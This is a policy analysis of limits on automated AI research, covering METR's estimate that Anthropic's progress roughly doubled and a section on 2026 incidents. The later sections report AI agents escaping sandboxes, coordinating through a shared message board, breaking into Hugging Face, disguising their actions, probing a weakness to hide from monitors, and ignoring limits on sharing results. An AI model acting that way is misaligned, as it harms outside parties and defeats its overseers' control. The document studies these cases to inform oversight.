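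Compute need not stay fixed either. More capable models bring in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and therefore more experiments. This wider loop is slower because companies have to build data centres and find electricity for them. It could also meet political resistance. Local opposition helped to stop at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Even so, the loop could ease a shortage of experiments over several years.

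Forecasts vary widely. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. The median among superforecasters, people with unusually good prediction records, was 8%. Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of months.

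*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people from AI companies, universities and other organisations, held in August and September 2025. Twenty named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 interviews contained technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven mentioned compute as a possible limit and five mentioned data.

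Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while those at universities more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers can see unpublished progress, but their employers benefit from high expectations. Academics told the interviewers that talk of an intelligence explosion could damage their reputations. The interviews can't establish how common these views are, because the sample was not random and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part.

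The participants were also split over red lines, meaning limits that should trigger a major response from companies or governments. One participant called them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A precise limit, such as a test score, is easier to enforce but may have little to do with the danger. A limit could also block useful work if set too early or be useless if set too late.

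Almost all the participants favoured more transparency, including those who opposed red lines. Companies could start with the figures that Cunningham and colleagues request, such as how quickly their algorithms are improving and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. Publishing these figures would not slow research, and would help regulators decide whether a cap needs to cover experiments, AI researchers or both.

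## Whether anyone can measure the acceleration a limit depends on

Several of the proposed limits depend on how fast AI is improving. Anthropic's threshold depends on whether the pace of progress has doubled, and OpenAI's Critical level can depend on whether a generation's worth of progress has taken a fifth of the usual time. The AI Futures Project would raise its minimum compute shares if models kept improving too quickly. Without a measurement of progress that companies, regulators and the public all trust, such limits could take effect a year late or not at all.

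Fixed limits, such as a $30 budget, a 5% share for capability research or a nine-month wait, apply whatever the pace of progress, so nobody has to measure acceleration to set them off. Somebody still has to check that companies comply, which isn't always easy. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic decides what counts as capability research, which its 14-day wait covers, and what counts as safety research, which is exempt. But an auditor with the company's logs could check a wait or a cap without estimating how much AI speeds up research.

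The choice between fixed and conditional limits therefore depends partly on how well anyone can measure acceleration. The best test so far has been at Anthropic, where an outside group has spent months trying to measure it.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, covers work between 12 August and 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held around 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models.

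The main evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

| METR's estimate | Current rate of improvement, relative to the earlier rate |
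|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across different choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement from all the evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

The overall judgement applies to well-specified tasks and compares October 2026 with March 2024 to October 2025. Some METR staff disagreed about it. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the result also seems to have surprised the team, so they are unlikely to have found a speed-up merely because they expected one.

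METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI, but calls this number substantially uncertain. Other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that more staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but they don't account for why it has lasted.

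Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and less through fully autonomous work. METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon contribute more. If this account is right, a company can double its pace while people still direct most of the research, and a limit that applies only to fully automated loops would not cover that speedup.

METR also looked for the bottlenecks that sceptics expect and found no evidence that algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This is only weak evidence against an early stall, because METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it says it is not confident in its current view.

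Readers can't settle the question for themselves, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. The findings did depend on it, and Anthropic's removals included the analysis of bottlenecks.

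### How firm the factor of two is

The all-developer figure of 1.4 poses the most difficulty for anyone applying a threshold of 2. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's early scores may understate how good its models were, in which case some of the measured acceleration isn't real. Or other developers may tune their models to the benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case Anthropic's record is the better guide.

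Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the opposite possibility, that Anthropic's scores are inflated because it tunes its models to its internal benchmarks. Epoch could check this by testing the released models independently, but it can't test the three unreleased ones, which matter most here.

The same article suggested that Mythos Preview, the model behind the spring jump, was simply larger than its predecessors, and that progress might therefore slow again as compute returned to trend. METR's finding about training compute makes this a less likely explanation for the whole year.

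The index also covers work that a computer or another model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. These include much of the open-ended research that agents did badly in the shadow evaluations. METR also says its estimate could be too low, because some growth rates have risen again recently and the index has sometimes understated how much a model's practical effects grew.

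A small error in one score can change whether progress appears to have doubled. Suppose the index used to rise by 15 points a year and has risen by 28.5 in the past year, which is 1.9 times as fast. If the newest model's score is off by 3 points, the true factor is 2.1 if the score is too low, or 1.7 if it is too high.

Anthropic's own estimates have moved by similar amounts. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, the company put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 at about 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes data from newer unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Haiku estimate and METR's share much of their data, so they don't independently confirm each other, but the difference between them shows the danger of measuring only released models. Mowshowitz writes that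 on public data alone, someone could have argued that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace.

### What staff say about their own speed

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, those using the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

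It is hard to say what a 12-fold gain means. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a literal reading of the fourfold gain that staff reported in the spring. Under this reading, the company would be equally happy with its AI or with no AI and employees who worked four times as fast, in meetings and reading as well as coding. A 12-fold gain would then mean that staff did a year's work in a month, and the author thought even a fourfold gain in this sense very unlikely.

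People may also speed up tasks that were not worth much. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how AI tools had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but estimated that the value of the work had increased by only 1.4 to 2 times. Asked about different dates, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. Answers like these may reveal a trend if the question stays the same, even when nobody can trust the absolute figures.

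Cotra nevertheless finds the 12-fold figure plausible, because she reaches a similar one by working backwards from METR's result. She did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her calculation has three steps:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
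2. Researchers need experiments as well as time. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of this, the necessary gain may be about ten times.

The agreement between 10 and 12 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second step assumes an elasticity of 1 between compute and labour. At an elasticity of 2, the same algorithmic speed-up would need only about three to six times as much labour, and at 0.5 no amount of extra labour would be enough.

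Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions of their own productivity. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR argues from this that coding agents alone must have made researchers more than twice as productive, though he gives this as a personal opinion and others at METR disagree (Kwa, 2026). The argument assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it used to be. If AI takes twice as many lines to do the same job, an eightfold rise in code is only a fourfold rise in work done.

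### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's AI research Claude leads. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise the work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

This measure is useful for tracking how much direction people have handed over, and a rule about human control could use it, but it is a poor measure of speed. Suppose a project's tasks must happen one after another. If Claude does its 26% instantly and the rest takes as long as before, the project takes 74% of the original time, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. There is no speed-up if Claude takes as long as a person would.

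The share can also rise if cheap agents start projects that nobody would have bothered with before, which replaces no human work. The share also leaves out Claude's help on work led by people, which METR was told is the main source of the speed-up. An index of 26% is therefore compatible with almost no acceleration or a great deal.

Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the trend, in which Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by the middle of 2027 and research there could plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. The trend is a weak basis for that forecast because it covers only a few months of rapid growth from a very low starting point.

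### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Anthropic's public account of its position changed several times during 2026. In its February Risk Report, it argued that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, relying partly on a survey of its staff. METR criticised this argument in May, saying that the survey had a small sample, badly framed questions and too few answer options, and that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR also said that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could automate all of it.

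METR still accepted the conclusion, because its own tests and other evidence suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do research and development unaided in key fields. But it said it would probably have disagreed if it had only had Anthropic's evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that this evidence included internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see.

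The August Risk Report did address partial automation. In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up from AI, but by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

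METR calculated from the private figures that one early indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Describing this as "less than 2" was accurate but misleading, because the number was so uncertain. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

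On 2 November, Anthropic warned investors that it might soon meet the threshold. Four days later, after METR's assessment appeared, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already met it, because the pace of progress had roughly doubled and AI was probably the main reason.

Her reading is reasonable but not certain. Anthropic has to double its old pace and also reach double the pace it would now expect without much help from AI. Suppose progress has exactly doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2 times the old one, so the current pace is only about 1.7 times what people could manage alone. With the same 80% share, the pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one to meet the second condition. METR would not be surprised by a figure that high, but its central estimate is well below that.

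Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and the officer responsible for its scaling policy, replied to METR's assessment the day it came out. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would harm Anthropic commercially and could show other developers how to go faster. He promised a company report within weeks on the speed of progress and on where Anthropic stood against its policy.

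On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in its share-offering documents that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had said in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are consistent because the policy lets Anthropic act on acceleration it expects.

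A good reason to allow expectations is that benchmark scores show an acceleration only after it has happened. In the October filing, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. In the next version, it added that this had already happened once.

However, a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence it could not share because of the redactions. As of 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement of the determination on Anthropic's news or policy pages, and the latest dated entry on the policy page was still the August Risk Report.

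### How little other companies report

Anthropic is probably the best documented of the leading developers. Besides the gaps in reporting on automation and on compute for AI-directed experiments, Sarma and colleagues, writing for the research institute RAND in October 2026, found that companies do not systematically report how much of their models' improvement comes from AI-generated ideas.

Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether faster research comes from AI, larger budgets or a few good human ideas. Several companies say that AI writes most of their new code, but outsiders can't infer the speed of research from that alone.

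The missing compute figures also make it harder to limit research compute. A regulator that wanted to halve the compute used for AI-directed experiments wouldn't know the current amount. The cut would also affect a company's research very differently if those experiments used 5% of its research compute than if they used 50%.

### What a usable trigger would need

A company and its regulator should agree on the calculation before either knows the result. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending only on how it analysed the data, so a company that could choose the analysis afterwards could avoid almost any threshold. The rule should specify the index, the baseline period and the models to count, which should include unreleased ones. It should also state whether the threshold is double the old pace of progress or double the pace people could now achieve without AI.

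The rule also needs to handle uncertainty. On METR's main analysis, a trigger based on the central estimate reaching 2 would not have fired. One based on the upper end of the interval would have fired easily, and one based on the lower end would still be some way from firing. A regulator could combine these triggers. When the upper end passed 2, the company might have to report every month and rehearse shutting down its research agents. It would have to slow down only when the lower end passed 2, or when an evaluator judged that waiting for more data was too dangerous.

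Benchmarks alone would reveal an acceleration too slowly. Suppose the index normally rises by 15 points a year and any score may be off by up to 3 points. If the pace doubled, the newest models would pull ahead of the old trend by 1.25 points a month, and it would take almost five months for the gap to reach 6 points, the most that errors in two scores could produce. By then the company would have made nearly ten months of progress at the old rate.

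Records of inputs could give an earlier warning. These include spending on AI agents, the compute used for experiments that agents design, and the hours people spend on each experiment. Companies can collect most of these records automatically, and METR saw some of Anthropic's, including its spending on agents over time. None measures acceleration directly, so they would be a better reason to investigate than to stop.

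Companies could also measure the effect of AI by experiment. They could have people do a random selection of research tasks without AI, then compare the time taken and the quality of the results with similar tasks done with it. This would take up researchers' time and would be difficult for projects that last months. But it would not depend on researchers' impressions of their own productivity, and it could include the messy tasks that the benchmarks leave out.

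The evaluator needs the right to publish the result. McCandlish's worry about helping competitors is a good reason to redact training methods, but a much weaker reason to hide the estimate on which a limit depends. METR published its figure of 1.9 and the interval around it without explaining how Anthropic had achieved the speed-up. A trigger could require the same for forecasts, so the public would know the expected rate and its margin of error. A second evaluator, or a government body with access to the unredacted report, could check the evidence the company kept confidential.

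METR's estimate covers only Anthropic, so an industry-wide trigger would need comparable figures from every leading developer. If a company refused to supply them, the regulator could apply a fixed compute share to that company instead until it did.

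## What happened in 2026 when research and training runs had to be stopped

A limit on automated research helps only if somebody notices when agents break it and stops the work. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had to stop work after their agents broke into other organisations' computers. These agents were in tests or training runs, so the cases can't show how a loop that redesigns itself would behave. But the agents worked for long periods without a person directing each step, inside limits that the developers expected to hold, much as agents in a research loop would.

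### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release, could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a particular flaw and tells it to exploit only that flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox (a closed environment) with no direct route to the internet.

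Some of the tasks were probably impossible. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass and discovered they could leave messages for one another on an internal service that the sandboxes shared. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there.

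Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code inside Hugging Face's production systems, obtained passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories.

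Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. The agents had already found a way to produce the text that counted as a correct answer. But they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw, so they searched for ways to fool it. OpenAI's scorer did not read the transcripts, so the agents could have passed by submitting the text.

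OpenAI says instead that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. In both accounts, the agents attacked a real company to improve a test score. Their written reasoning showed they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined it because it might help the group. A research loop that keeps whatever raises its score could create similar pressure, especially if one of its experiments can't succeed by permitted means.

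Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) explains that OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 7 and 13 July and excluded its safeguards and its own response. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of the material, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for the restrictions and wanted investigators to be as independent as those who examine plane crashes.

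### Two months of warnings

The evidence about missed warnings comes mostly from OpenAI. Its agents began leaving messages for one another during training in May. By 26 May, some had accessed the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access around that time.

On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, which on-call staff traced to an ExploitGym run. They saw that the agents were using the shared service as a message board, but advised that the run did not have to stop. A week later, the agents' traffic crashed the service. Responders then found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service, so the responders rebuilt it and blocked the flaw. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet early the next day.

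The repair had not removed the causes. The test still contained impossible tasks, and the research model had trained while agents were using the first message board. Rebuilding the service deleted the old messages but not what the model had learned. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time how important the message board was.

The attack ended before OpenAI knew about it. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process unexpectedly killed them, since there was no sign that they had all run out of budget. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's next alarm came on 19 July. The company connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, 23 days after the on-call staff had let the earlier run continue.

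### Which limits were missing or failed

The main failure was in the separation between runs. Suppose 20,000 isolated agents each have a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a way out. There is about an 86% chance that at least one will succeed, but on average only two will. If the agents can share what they find, one success may be enough to let hundreds out. The group also did things that Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability could not have done, however long it ran.

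The agents had budgets, but some were large enough for several days of work, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked. Sharing notes and results also weakened the limits on individual agents. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which later directed hundreds of others. Agents with little budget left volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own chances of success, because the results would help the rest. Developers who set a budget for each run should therefore also consider what all the runs could do together.

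OpenAI had switched off its subject filters to measure what the models could do without them. It says its normal filters would have flagged the agents' work. This may be true, but a test of dangerous abilities can't block the abilities it is measuring, so it has to depend on containment and monitoring.

A self-modification gate might have helped during training, but it would not have applied to the later attack, because the agents were not changing their own weights. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the research model's training runs, it found that the model had tried to exploit the training environment more often as the run went on. Some attempts had earned rewards, which made the model more likely to try again. Tests at fixed intervals, which a safety case could require, might have revealed this trend. OpenAI now plans to set thresholds for intervening during training.

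### The other incidents

OpenAI had stopped staff from using another model before it understood the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes that model, which was built to work on one problem for a long time. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that the company's earlier tests had not covered.

One of these failures happened on a task much like a research loop. In an internal test, the model had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a better schedule for lowering the learning rate near the end of training, which is the kind of improvement Karpathy's loop is meant to find. OpenAI had told it to share results only on the company's Slack, but the benchmark's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model followed those instead. The result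 was harmless, but it shows that an agent can do good research and still ignore a limit on where to share the results.

Anthropic had similar problems on a smaller scale. It reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which Claude had gained access to real systems without permission, which it grouped into three incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to an outside partner's test environment, which was connected to the internet by mistake. In a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, the testers had deliberately provided internet access, and Claude Mythos 5 used it to take unauthorised actions, so better isolation alone would not have solved that problem.

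In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company paused training again. That month, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

This was a setback after good results with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had built tests from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. If the report about GPT-6.1 is right, a model's good behaviour in such tests is weak evidence that its successor will behave well.

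### What the companies stopped

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the August measures, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* covers the September ones. The details about Anthropic come from Reuters, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) and OODA Loop's article of the same title, which repeats part of the Axios article. Where a company gave no starting date, the table uses the date of the announcement or report.

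| Date in 2026 | What stopped | Cause | Length | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced 20 July | Staff access to OpenAI's long-running model | Failures that earlier tests had missed | Not stated | New tests, monitoring of whole tasks and more control for users |
| 20–25 July | ExploitGym, then all training and use of the research model behind the attack | The Hugging Face attack | No restart reported | Separate approval for each use, with restrictions |
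| Announced 18 August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The attack, and signs that Astra might have critical hacking ability | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements, after smaller trial runs |
| Announced 31 August | Outside cyber evaluations of Anthropic's unreleased models, and briefly its internal ones | The three incidents disclosed in July | Several weeks for the outside tests | New safeguards |
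| Announced 31 August | Anthropic's higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | The same | Several weeks for most | Manual review or better monitoring tools for those still paused |
| 20 September | OpenAI's reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | A research model's unauthorised internet access | 11 days | Attack tests, repairs, better monitoring and shutdown systems, and no internet access |
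| Reported 28 September | The planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Failure to stay reliably within its authorised scope | Release dropped | None reported |

Most of the stops were partial. In August, for example, OpenAI let some research continue under stricter controls and moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. This was sensible because a company needs some of that work to decide when it can restart the rest.

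### What had restarted by December

Most of the work appears to have restarted by December. OpenAI resumed its largest run on 28 August. After the second pause, it resumed frontier training and internal use on 1 October. In November, it released GPT-6.2 Astra without having released GPT-6.1.

Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold at the start of September, and OpenAI does not seem to have said what happened to them. OpenAI put the research model behind the attack into restricted storage, and there is no report that it has used the model since.

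Anthropic had restarted external cyber evaluations and most reinforcement learning by 31 August. Some high-risk training environments were still paused then, and the company does not appear to have announced whether they have reopened.

### Lessons for a research loop

Hundreds of the Hugging Face agents broke the rules even though they knew that only one method was allowed. A loop's limits therefore have to work even when agents disregard their instructions. Agents should not be able to change the loop's network controls, permissions or budget meter, and no single shared service should be able to undo the separation between runs.

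Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, where agents had tested ways to disguise their actions. These were small experiments aimed at the automatic scorer, and OpenAI says it saw none affect the logs that its graders and monitors used. OpenAI's account is hard to reconcile fully with that of Wijk and colleagues. In October, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that a separate review by METR and Redwood had found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed the problems affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the repairs.

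Someone also needs to be able to see all the runs together. An odd message from one agent may look like a harmless mistake unless the reviewer can see a thousand messages that together look like a coordinated project. Random sampling can easily miss rare incidents. If Anthropic had checked 1,000 of its 141,006 runs at random, it would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six bad ones.

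OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers. OpenAI also says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it reached that conclusion after it knew what the attack looked like, so the system might do less well against an unfamiliar one.

An alarm is useful only if the person who receives it has the authority and the means to stop the run. In June, a correct alarm led to the wrong decision. Under OpenAI's new rules, when a serious alarm goes off, on-call teams should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds. The operators of a research loop could name one person per shift who can stop any run without asking the researchers whose deadlines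 depend on it.

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym within about a day of the July alarm, but took until 25 July to stop all training and use of the research model. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more checkpoint from the same family. The operators of a loop that can start other runs would need an up-to-date list of those runs and should rehearse shutting them all down.

The conditions for restarting should be written before anything goes wrong, while nobody is under pressure to resume. After the crash in early July, OpenAI fixed the flaw it had found and restarted within two days. Before the October restart, it had teams of agents try to break out of the rebuilt environments. The agents reached the internet despite the improvements made in August, and the company repaired the weaknesses they had used. For a loop, the conditions could require that the cause is known, that an attempt to repeat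 the incident has failed, and that someone outside the project has approved the restart. OpenAI's later proposal for safety cases would require similar evidence before a frontier training run begins.

### Whether voluntary brakes work

OpenAI presents its August pause as proof that it will slow down when safety requires it. No law appears to have forced it to hold back its largest run, and it says the security work caused great cost and delay. Anthropic also paused some kinds of training and testing for several weeks. The decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra is perhaps the best example of a safeguard working, because the reported reason was a test result rather than an attack. But that decision only stopped a public release, and a model can cause harm inside a company without being released.

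The less favourable reading is that the companies acted only after their agents had harmed someone. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. OpenAI paused in September, just over three weeks after restarting its largest run under stricter rules. By late October, it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Anthropic admits that its tests before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot and possibly the last.

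Both readings are partly right. The companies stopped important work once they understood the danger, but they were slow to recognise it, and stopping earlier would have prevented more harm. The known training pauses lasted days or weeks, and each company decided for itself when to resume. Their behaviour in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of whether they would accept a pause of many months while a competitor continued.
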